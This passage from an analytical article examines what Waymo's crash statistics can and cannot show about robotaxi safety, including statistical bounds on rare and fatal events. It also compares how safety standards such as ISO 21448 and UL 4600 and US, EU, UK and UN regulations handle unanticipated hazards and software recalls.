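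The Los Angeles crash rate, calculated from Waymo's mileage, fell from about 14 per million miles in 2024 to about seven in 2025. Part of the fall comes from a change in reporting rules. On 16 June 2025 NHTSA raised the amount of damage that makes a crash reportable, so companies no longer had to report many minor crashes of the kind they had reported in 2024.

Injuries and airbag deployments give a better test because companies had to report them throughout. Waymo's latest comparison and its earlier one, which ended in December 2025, make it possible to isolate the first half of 2026 in the four cities both cover.

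| | To December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 170.7 million | 92.0 million |
| Injury crashes | 122 (0.71 per million miles) | 54 (0.59) |
| Crashes with an airbag deployed | 48 (0.28) | 30 (0.33) |

The injury rate fell by 18 per cent and the airbag rate rose by 16 per cent, but with counts this small, either change could easily be due to chance. The yearly figures from Teoh and colleagues have the same limitation. The rate of police-reportable crashes fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, but the 2023 figure is based on 16 crashes.

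Serious crashes have therefore stayed rare as the service has grown, but there is no clear evidence that they are becoming rarer. The cars could be driving better and still have serious crashes at the same rate if they now drive on harder roads. Los Angeles, where Waymo's injury rate is the highest of the five cities, accounted for 22 per cent of the earlier miles and 32 per cent of the later ones.

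### Failures that crash totals miss

Crash totals mainly measure how well a car handles common conflicts. In Waymo's comparison, intersection and rear-end crashes make up more than half of the injury crashes expected of human drivers. An automated car can avoid many of these by obeying the speed limit and never getting distracted, even if it is no better than a human driver at recognising a closed lane.

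Passing a stopped school bus or entering a closed freeway lane adds nothing to the crash total if no crash results. Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways, and its five cities don't include San Antonio, where a flood swept a car away.

Waymo's comparison with human drivers also omits some real crashes. It counts only those in which something touches the Waymo, because police databases treat human-driven cars the same way. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101 in San Francisco, where it stopped in the right-hand lane just beyond the entrance ramp. More than two minutes later, an SUV steering around it hit a pickup, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026). Two people complained of back pain. Waymo reported the crash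 to NHTSA, but the comparison excludes it.

Understanding AI reviewed 78 Waymo crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or an airbag deployment. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. The reviewers concluded that other drivers' mistakes caused most of the crashes, and that Waymo's own mistakes were nearly always due to excessive caution, such as stopping in the wrong place. These findings support Waymo's general safety claim, and they also show why a review that starts with crashes will find few errors like those involving school buses.

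A rare fault can injure people while barely changing the average crash rate. If a fault caused one injury crash every 100 million miles, it would raise Waymo's rate from 0.67 to 0.68 per million miles.

Waymo argues that its crash rate could not be so low if its cars could not handle the challenging situations that people meet over a lifetime. It points out that its cars drive millions of miles a week, so they regularly encounter pedestrians stepping out from behind parked cars and drivers running red lights. The argument works for these dangers because handling them badly often causes a crash. It is much weaker for illegally passing a school bus, which a car can do many times before a child happens to be in the way.

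### What a record without deaths can prove

Fatal crashes are so rare that having none is weak evidence of safety until the mileage is enormous. If fatal crashes occur at a constant rate λ per mile, the chance of having none in n miles is e^(−λn). That chance falls to 5 per cent when λn is about 3, so after n miles without a fatal crash, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is about 3/n.

American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would need to drive 250 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its rate was lower. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), written for the RAND Corporation, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock made the same calculation with a slightly lower death rate and got 275 million miles. It would take 100 cars about 12.5 years to cover that distance, driving day and night at 25 mph. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per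 cent would take 8.8 billion miles.

Waymo has now passed 250 million miles. The Los Angeles Times describes three fatal crashes that involved a Waymo, none of which appeared to be Waymo's fault. Two of them, in San Francisco and Arizona, happened before July 2026. With two events, the upper bound becomes 6.3/n, or about 2.3 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Human drivers were involved in 2.2 per 100 million miles in the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied. Waymo's observed rate is only about a third of that, but the data do not quite rule out a true rate as high as the human one. Waymo itself says it has driven too few miles to draw a conclusion about deaths.

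Less severe crashes happen more often, so it takes far fewer miles to measure their rate. In 2020, Schwall and colleagues considered 6.1 million miles enough to detect moderate or large differences in the rate of the mildest collisions. Waymo's evidence can therefore be strong for injuries but inconclusive for deaths.

The same bound applies to near misses. If cars illegally pass 24 stopped school buses and nobody is hurt, this shows only that the chance of injury on each pass is below about 12.5 per cent (3/24).

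### How many surprises remain

The Good–Turing estimate also works for a developer's log of surprises. If 200 of 1,000 logged surprises are each the only one of their kind, about 20 per cent of the next surprises will be of a kind not in the log.

This works because an event picked at random from the log has a 200 in 1,000 chance of being the only one of its kind. The next event on the road should be of a new kind about as often, provided that the roads and the software stay the same. The estimate covers only surprises that the developer noticed, and it doesn't measure how dangerous the new ones will be.

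The number of different rare hazards matters as much as their combined frequency. If one fleet faces ten hazards that each occur once per million miles, and another faces 10,000 that each occur once per billion miles, both meet a hazard every 100,000 miles on average. If every hazard is equally likely to cause a crash, the fleets also have the same crash rate, so crash totals cannot show which fleet faces more kinds of hazards.

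The difference appears when engineers start fixing things. The chance that a fleet has met a particular hazard with rate r after n miles is

1 − e^(−rn)

The table shows what happens after 100 million miles, assuming engineers recognise every hazard the fleet meets and start repairs at the end of that period.

| | 10 common hazards | 10,000 rare hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Events in the log | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
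| Kinds of hazard met | 10 | about 950 |
| Chance that the next event is of a new kind | almost none | about 90% |
| Risk removed by fixing every kind met | almost all | about 9.5% |

The second fleet's engineers would have made about 950 successful repairs and left more than 90 per cent of the risk in place. Removing half the risk would take 693 million miles, or about three and a half years at Waymo's pace in early 2026. Removing 90 per cent would take 2.3 billion miles.

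These figures assume that each repair fixes only one kind of hazard. If the 10,000 hazards formed groups of ten, and a repair for one fixed the whole group, the fleet would need to encounter only one hazard from each group. After 100 million miles, it would have removed 63 per cent of the risk instead of 9.5 per cent. Whether repairs transfer to similar situations may therefore matter more than how many miles the fleet drives.

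No developer has published the counts needed to tell which of these fleets its own resembles. Koopman thinks the real distribution may have so many rare events that training for enough of them is impractical. He accepts that a developer need not catch them all if the remaining risk is acceptable, but he thinks robotaxis have not reached that point and are "easily a decade away". Waymo's injury record is serious evidence against this view, because hazards can have caused no more than the 183 injury crashes counted in its comparison. The record offers less reassurance about a hazard that has so far caused only near misses, or one that could hurt many people at once.

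### Old miles and new software

Waymo pools the 271.3 million miles driven by all its software versions because splitting them by version would leave too few crashes to analyse. It notes that researchers do the same when they study emergency braking across several carmakers. Pooling is reasonable for estimating the service's overall effect, but it cannot establish that the latest version is safe. If one release covers 30 million miles without a death, which is about two months of Waymo's driving in early 2026, the upper bound on its fatal crash rate is ten per 100 million miles. The school-bus fault that Waymo recalled came from an update, so a good record before that release did not rule it out.

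As a fleet drives more miles, news reports of a rare hazard become more frequent even if the cars are no worse. A hazard that a fleet meets once per 100 million miles would appear about once a year at two million miles a week, and about every six months at four million. People on the road would still face twice as many of these events, which is why Koopman wants developers to fix a hazard the first time they see it.

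Before driverless fleets had much mileage, journalists often judged progress by California's disengagement reports. The state's DMV required companies testing automated cars to report each year how often the technology failed or a test driver took over for safety. These figures depend heavily on where a company tests. If a company's cars average one disengagement per 10,000 miles in the suburbs and ten in the city centre, raising the share of city driving from 10 per cent to 50 per cent increases the overall rate from 1.9 to 5.5 per 10,000 miles, even though the software is the same.

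Disengagement counts, like counts of takeovers from Tesla's FSD, include both dangerous and trivial errors and leave out those the driver missed. Companies can also disagree about which takeovers were necessary for safety. A cautious driver who intervenes early makes the software look worse, so a company could improve its figure by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over.

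## What standards and regulators require developers to show

Safety standards require a developer to argue in writing that the remaining risk is acceptable, and to keep checking that argument after release. They require this because a crash record like Waymo's cannot show that the next software release is safe, or how many rare hazards the cars have yet to meet. The standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. Regulators decide separately what a company must report.

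### Three standards

Under ISO 21448, the source of the grid of known and unknown scenarios, the developer first identifies hazards by working out how the car's intended behaviour could cause harm, then looks for the triggering conditions that would lead to them. Rahmani and colleagues distinguish two ways of finding unusual situations, and both apply to the search for triggering conditions. Data-driven methods search recordings for odd patterns. Knowledge-driven methods rely on experts, past incidents and theoretical models, so developers can use them to identify a condition before any car has encountered it.

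Because developers cannot test unknown scenarios one by one, they set an acceptance criterion, such as a risk no higher than that of human driving, and a validation target, the amount of evidence needed to show that the system meets the criterion. ISO 21448 leaves both numbers to the developer. If the criterion is at most one hazardous event per million miles, the 3/n rule gives a target of three million miles without a hazardous event. That target is valid only if the test miles resemble the driving that follows, which is doubtful when a service moves to a new city. After release, the developer must watch for hazards it missed, assess them and act on them.

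UL 4600, which the American standards body UL first published in 2020, covers the whole safety case. Koopman was its principal author. The standard lists what the argument must cover and requires an independent assessment, but it sets no minimum level of driving performance. Its most useful idea here is the safety performance indicator (SPI), a measurement tied to one claim in the safety case and given a threshold. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the evidence no longer supports the claim, even if nobody has been hurt.

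Developers need to plan their response to an alarm of this kind. Hodge and colleagues recommend an update strategy that defines the immediate action, how engineers will assess the effect on safety, and how they will correct the cause.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the AI components of road vehicles. It explains how to turn a safety requirement for the whole car into requirements for a model and its data, and how to argue that the model meets them. For example, engineers applying ISO 21448 might identify low sun as a triggering condition, and ISO/PAS 8800 would then lead them to specify how many low-sun images the training and test data need. ISO/PAS 8800 overlaps with the other two standards because it also covers monitoring after release.

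### One requirement, followed through

Suppose a car must stay stopped for a school bus until the stop arm retracts. Under ISO 21448, engineers would list conditions that could make the car leave too soon. A lorry might hide the arm, the planner might calculate that the car is blocking the bus, or a remote agent might give a wrong answer. The engineers might then set a criterion of at most one illegal pass in 10,000 encounters. The validation target would be 30,000 encounters without a failure, which would take ten weeks for a fleet that meets 3,000 stopped buses a week. Much of that evidence would have to come from simulation and track tests, because collecting it on the road would expose children to an unproven system.

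Under ISO/PAS 8800, the model that recognises a school bus's stop arm would have its own requirement, perhaps a maximum miss rate at a given distance. The data specification would require examples of buses from several manufacturers, stop arms seen edge-on and lights at different points in their flash cycle. Waymo's recording session with seven Austin buses could have supplied such data.

In a UL 4600 safety case, the claim about illegal passes would rest on assumptions that engineers can measure. If s is the share of encounters in which the software passes illegally without asking anyone, q is the share in which it asks a remote agent, and e is the share of those requests that end in an illegal pass because of a wrong answer, the overall failure rate is

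P = s + q × e

Suppose s is 0.005 per cent, q is 1 per cent and e is 0.5 per cent. The failure rate is then 0.01 per cent, which just meets the criterion. If an update makes the software less certain and q rises to 4 per cent, the failure rate rises to 0.025 per cent, or one in 4,000, although the agents are as accurate as before.

Counting violations would reveal this slowly, because the expected number rises from 0.3 to 0.75 a week, and even at the higher rate there is a 47 per cent chance of a week with none. Requests for help rise from 30 to 120 a week, so an SPI on q would reveal the broken assumption within days.

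An SPI can test only an assumption that someone has written down. If nobody considered that the car might move off to clear the way for the bus, no indicator would track that decision. A direct count of illegal passes is a useful backup because it does not depend on knowing the cause. Waymo's engineers found the fault from the August 2025 release by investigating a rise in such a count.

### Binding rules in December 2026

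The table compares what each set of rules requires of a developer.

| Rules | Report surprises without a crash? | Prove that a fix worked? | Accept an outside audit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal | Only if they reveal a safety defect | No, but NHTSA can investigate the remedy | No |
| California | Some, such as immobilised cars and hard braking | Not routinely, but the DMV can require it before lifting a restriction | The DMV reviews a safety case, with no independent audit in its summary of the rules |
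| European Union | Yes | Yes, for significant new problems | Yes, by the approval authority or its technical service |
| Britain | Depends on regulations under the 2024 Act | Depends on the same regulations | The government must authorise the vehicle and can investigate the company |
| United Nations, not yet in force | Yes, if relevant to safety | The company must investigate and learn from events, but there is no numerical test | Yes, periodically |

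NHTSA's standing order on crash reporting covers only crashes, so it does not require companies to report a car that enters a closed lane and hits nothing. Since June 2025, companies have had five days to report more serious crashes, such as those involving a death or an airbag deployment. They report less serious crashes of automated vehicles monthly if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000.

Recall law covers some of these events. A company that decides its vehicles have a safety defect must notify NHTSA within five working days, whether or not anyone has crashed. The five days start when the company makes that decision, so taking months to decide can delay the notice by months. The notice must describe the defect, the remedy and the events that led to the decision, but it need not include test results for the remedy. The company's later quarterly reports give the number of vehicles repaired,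 but not the number of failures after the repair.

California adopted broader rules on 28 April 2026. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must report system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking and mileage. These requirements would cover many of the stops during the San Francisco power cut, but not necessarily a car that drives smoothly past a school bus.

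Police can report that kind of violation. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), officers who see an apparent traffic offence have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance since 1 July 2026, and the company has 72 hours to respond. These notices cover only violations that an officer sees, so they cannot replace a developer's own count.

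The DMV can also restrict a fleet's size, location, speed or operation in bad weather without suspending the whole service. In November, for example, it ordered Waymo to keep off freeways. Two other provisions address failures seen during the power cut, when one San Francisco dispatcher's call lasted 53 minutes. Companies must now answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can close an area to automated vehicles electronically, and the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes of receiving the message. Some of the rules take effect in stages.

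Before applying to deploy a light vehicle commercially, a company must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one. Driving 50,000 miles without a dangerous error would show only that the rate of such errors was probably below about one in 17,000 miles. Most of the evidence about rare events therefore has to come from the safety case, which the company must also prepare.

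The EU's rules require the most explicit reporting of unanticipated situations. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers automated parking and driverless vehicles in predefined areas or on predefined routes. It defines unreasonable risk as an overall risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. ISO 21448 lets the developer choose what counts as unreasonable risk.

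Manufacturers must report each year how often certain events occur per hour or kilometre. These include driving outside the ODD, failing to reach a safe stop when necessary, and discovering new safety-relevant scenarios. If a manufacturer changes the system to correct a significant new problem that involves unreasonable risk, it must report this within a month and describe any scenario it had not anticipated. The yearly report must also show that the manufacturer has adequately addressed such problems, and how. Authorities can ask for the supporting data.

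These reporting rules come close to a legal test of whether developers learn from unanticipated situations, but they have gaps. The manufacturer is the first to judge whether a problem is significant. The list of reportable events includes remote assistance only in connection with major failures of the system or vehicle, so a remote assistant's wrong answer about a school bus might not fit that category, although it could count as a new safety-relevant scenario. The reports go to the authorities and the Commission, but the rules do not require anyone to publish them.

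An approval must also include a certificate for the manufacturer's safety management system, the procedures it uses to control risk throughout a vehicle's life. Assessors examine simulation evidence too. If a simulation involves chance, engineers must be able to rerun it with identical results, and they must justify any mismatch with real driving. Wayve and Waymo would have to meet the same requirements if they used generated scenes to support an EU approval. However, assessors may not replace the manufacturer's judgement of the simulation team's expertise with their own.

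These rules have applied to few vehicles, because the EU's small-series scheme limits each vehicle type to 1,500 registrations a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* began lifting that limit in March 2026, but only for automated valet parking at speeds up to 30 km/h.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024, but much of it depends on detailed regulations. In June 2025 the government set the second half of 2027 as its target for full implementation. The Act requires safety principles meant to ensure that automated vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company must take legal responsibility for how an authorised vehicle drives, and withholding safety information can be a crime. Regulations can require companies to share data, which could include data on events without a crash. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate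 incidents to find causes rather than assign blame. They could examine a near miss the way the NTSB examined the school-bus incident in Austin.

### The United Nations rules

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum voted for the same rules for self-driving cars under two international agreements. Countries in the 1958 agreement accept each other's vehicle approvals. The 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China, does not provide for this, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

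Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the version for the 1998 agreement, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is complete. It does not bind developers until a country writes it into national law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country starts its own adoption process and gives the forum a reason if it cannot adopt the text. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not adopt it. China has prepared national rules based on the draft, with more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

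The version for the 1958 agreement, provisionally Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. UN News (2026) expected it to take effect in about a month, but the formal notice issued on 30 July gives countries six months to object (United Nations, 2026). The regulation will take effect at the end of that period unless more than one-fifth of the 62 parties, meaning at least 13, object. All the parties that voted in June supported it, so it will probably take effect in late January 2027.

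According to Sidley, the January draft calls for a safety management system with periodic internal and external audits, a safety case, and monitoring of cars in service. Manufacturers must investigate safety-relevant events, report them to the authorities and use the results to update their hazard analysis. The draft also requires that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but sets no numerical limits on performance.

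This flexibility is justified because a fixed list of tests would cover only situations that regulators had thought of. But two authorities could read the same safety case and disagree about whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The forum has been working on guidance to make interpretation more consistent. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records a European Commission proposal from April to clarify how reported events should be used in analysis and software updates. The proposal would also remove the word "expected" so that the explanation does not imply an obligation. A duty to learn from events may therefore be hard to enforce in a particular case.

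### Should a software fix be a recall?

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has called the word "recall" anachronistic for a remote software update. He has a point about the procedure, because Congress wrote the original law for physical defects that owners would learn about by letter and have repaired at a workshop. Waymo operates its own fleet and can update every car before it files a recall, as it did after the collisions with the towed pickup.

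A stronger argument is that if every candid description of a fault risks a recall and bad publicity, engineers have a reason to describe it vaguely or combine the correction with other changes. A procedure meant to expose defects could then make the company's own records less useful. A developer may also change hundreds of behaviours in one release, and it is often unclear whether a change corrects a defect or improves a system that was already acceptable. A company might postpone a minor but worthwhile change while lawyers decide how to classify it.

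Critics reply that outsiders would know much less without the recall filings. Waymo's recall reports are the main public source on what caused its utility-pole and school-bus faults, and outsiders could have learned little about those causes from crash statistics. A recall also commits the developer to a specific remedy that NHTSA can check, and the agency has opened recall queries into Tesla's Autopilot remedy and Waymo's school-bus remedy.

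Recall filings do not appear to have slowed the urgent repairs described here. Waymo finished installing its school-bus hotfix 23 days before it filed the recall report. This is stronger evidence against the complaint about delay than against the one about incentives, because outsiders cannot see the changes a company postponed or chose not to call a recall. Tesla, for example, left its updates for wet roads and turn lanes out of the Autopilot recall.

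The critics' case is stronger for learning about faults than for learning whether fixes work. Waymo filed its utility-pole report too early to include results. Evidence that problems continued after the Autopilot and school-bus remedies came mainly from NHTSA's own review and from cameras on Austin's buses.

Much of the dispute would disappear if regulators kept letting developers install fixes immediately but required them to publish the results. Regulators could also stop requiring letters to owners when the company owns the whole fleet. In return, the company could file a second public report six months later, giving the number of relevant encounters and failures before and after the change.

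Developers would probably object that encounter counts are trade secrets, and Waymo has already asked to keep its count of school-bus incidents confidential. The EU's yearly reports show that regulators can require rates instead of raw totals. A published failure rate for each software version would reveal little about how the software works, but it would let a school district check a company's claim to have fixed the problem.
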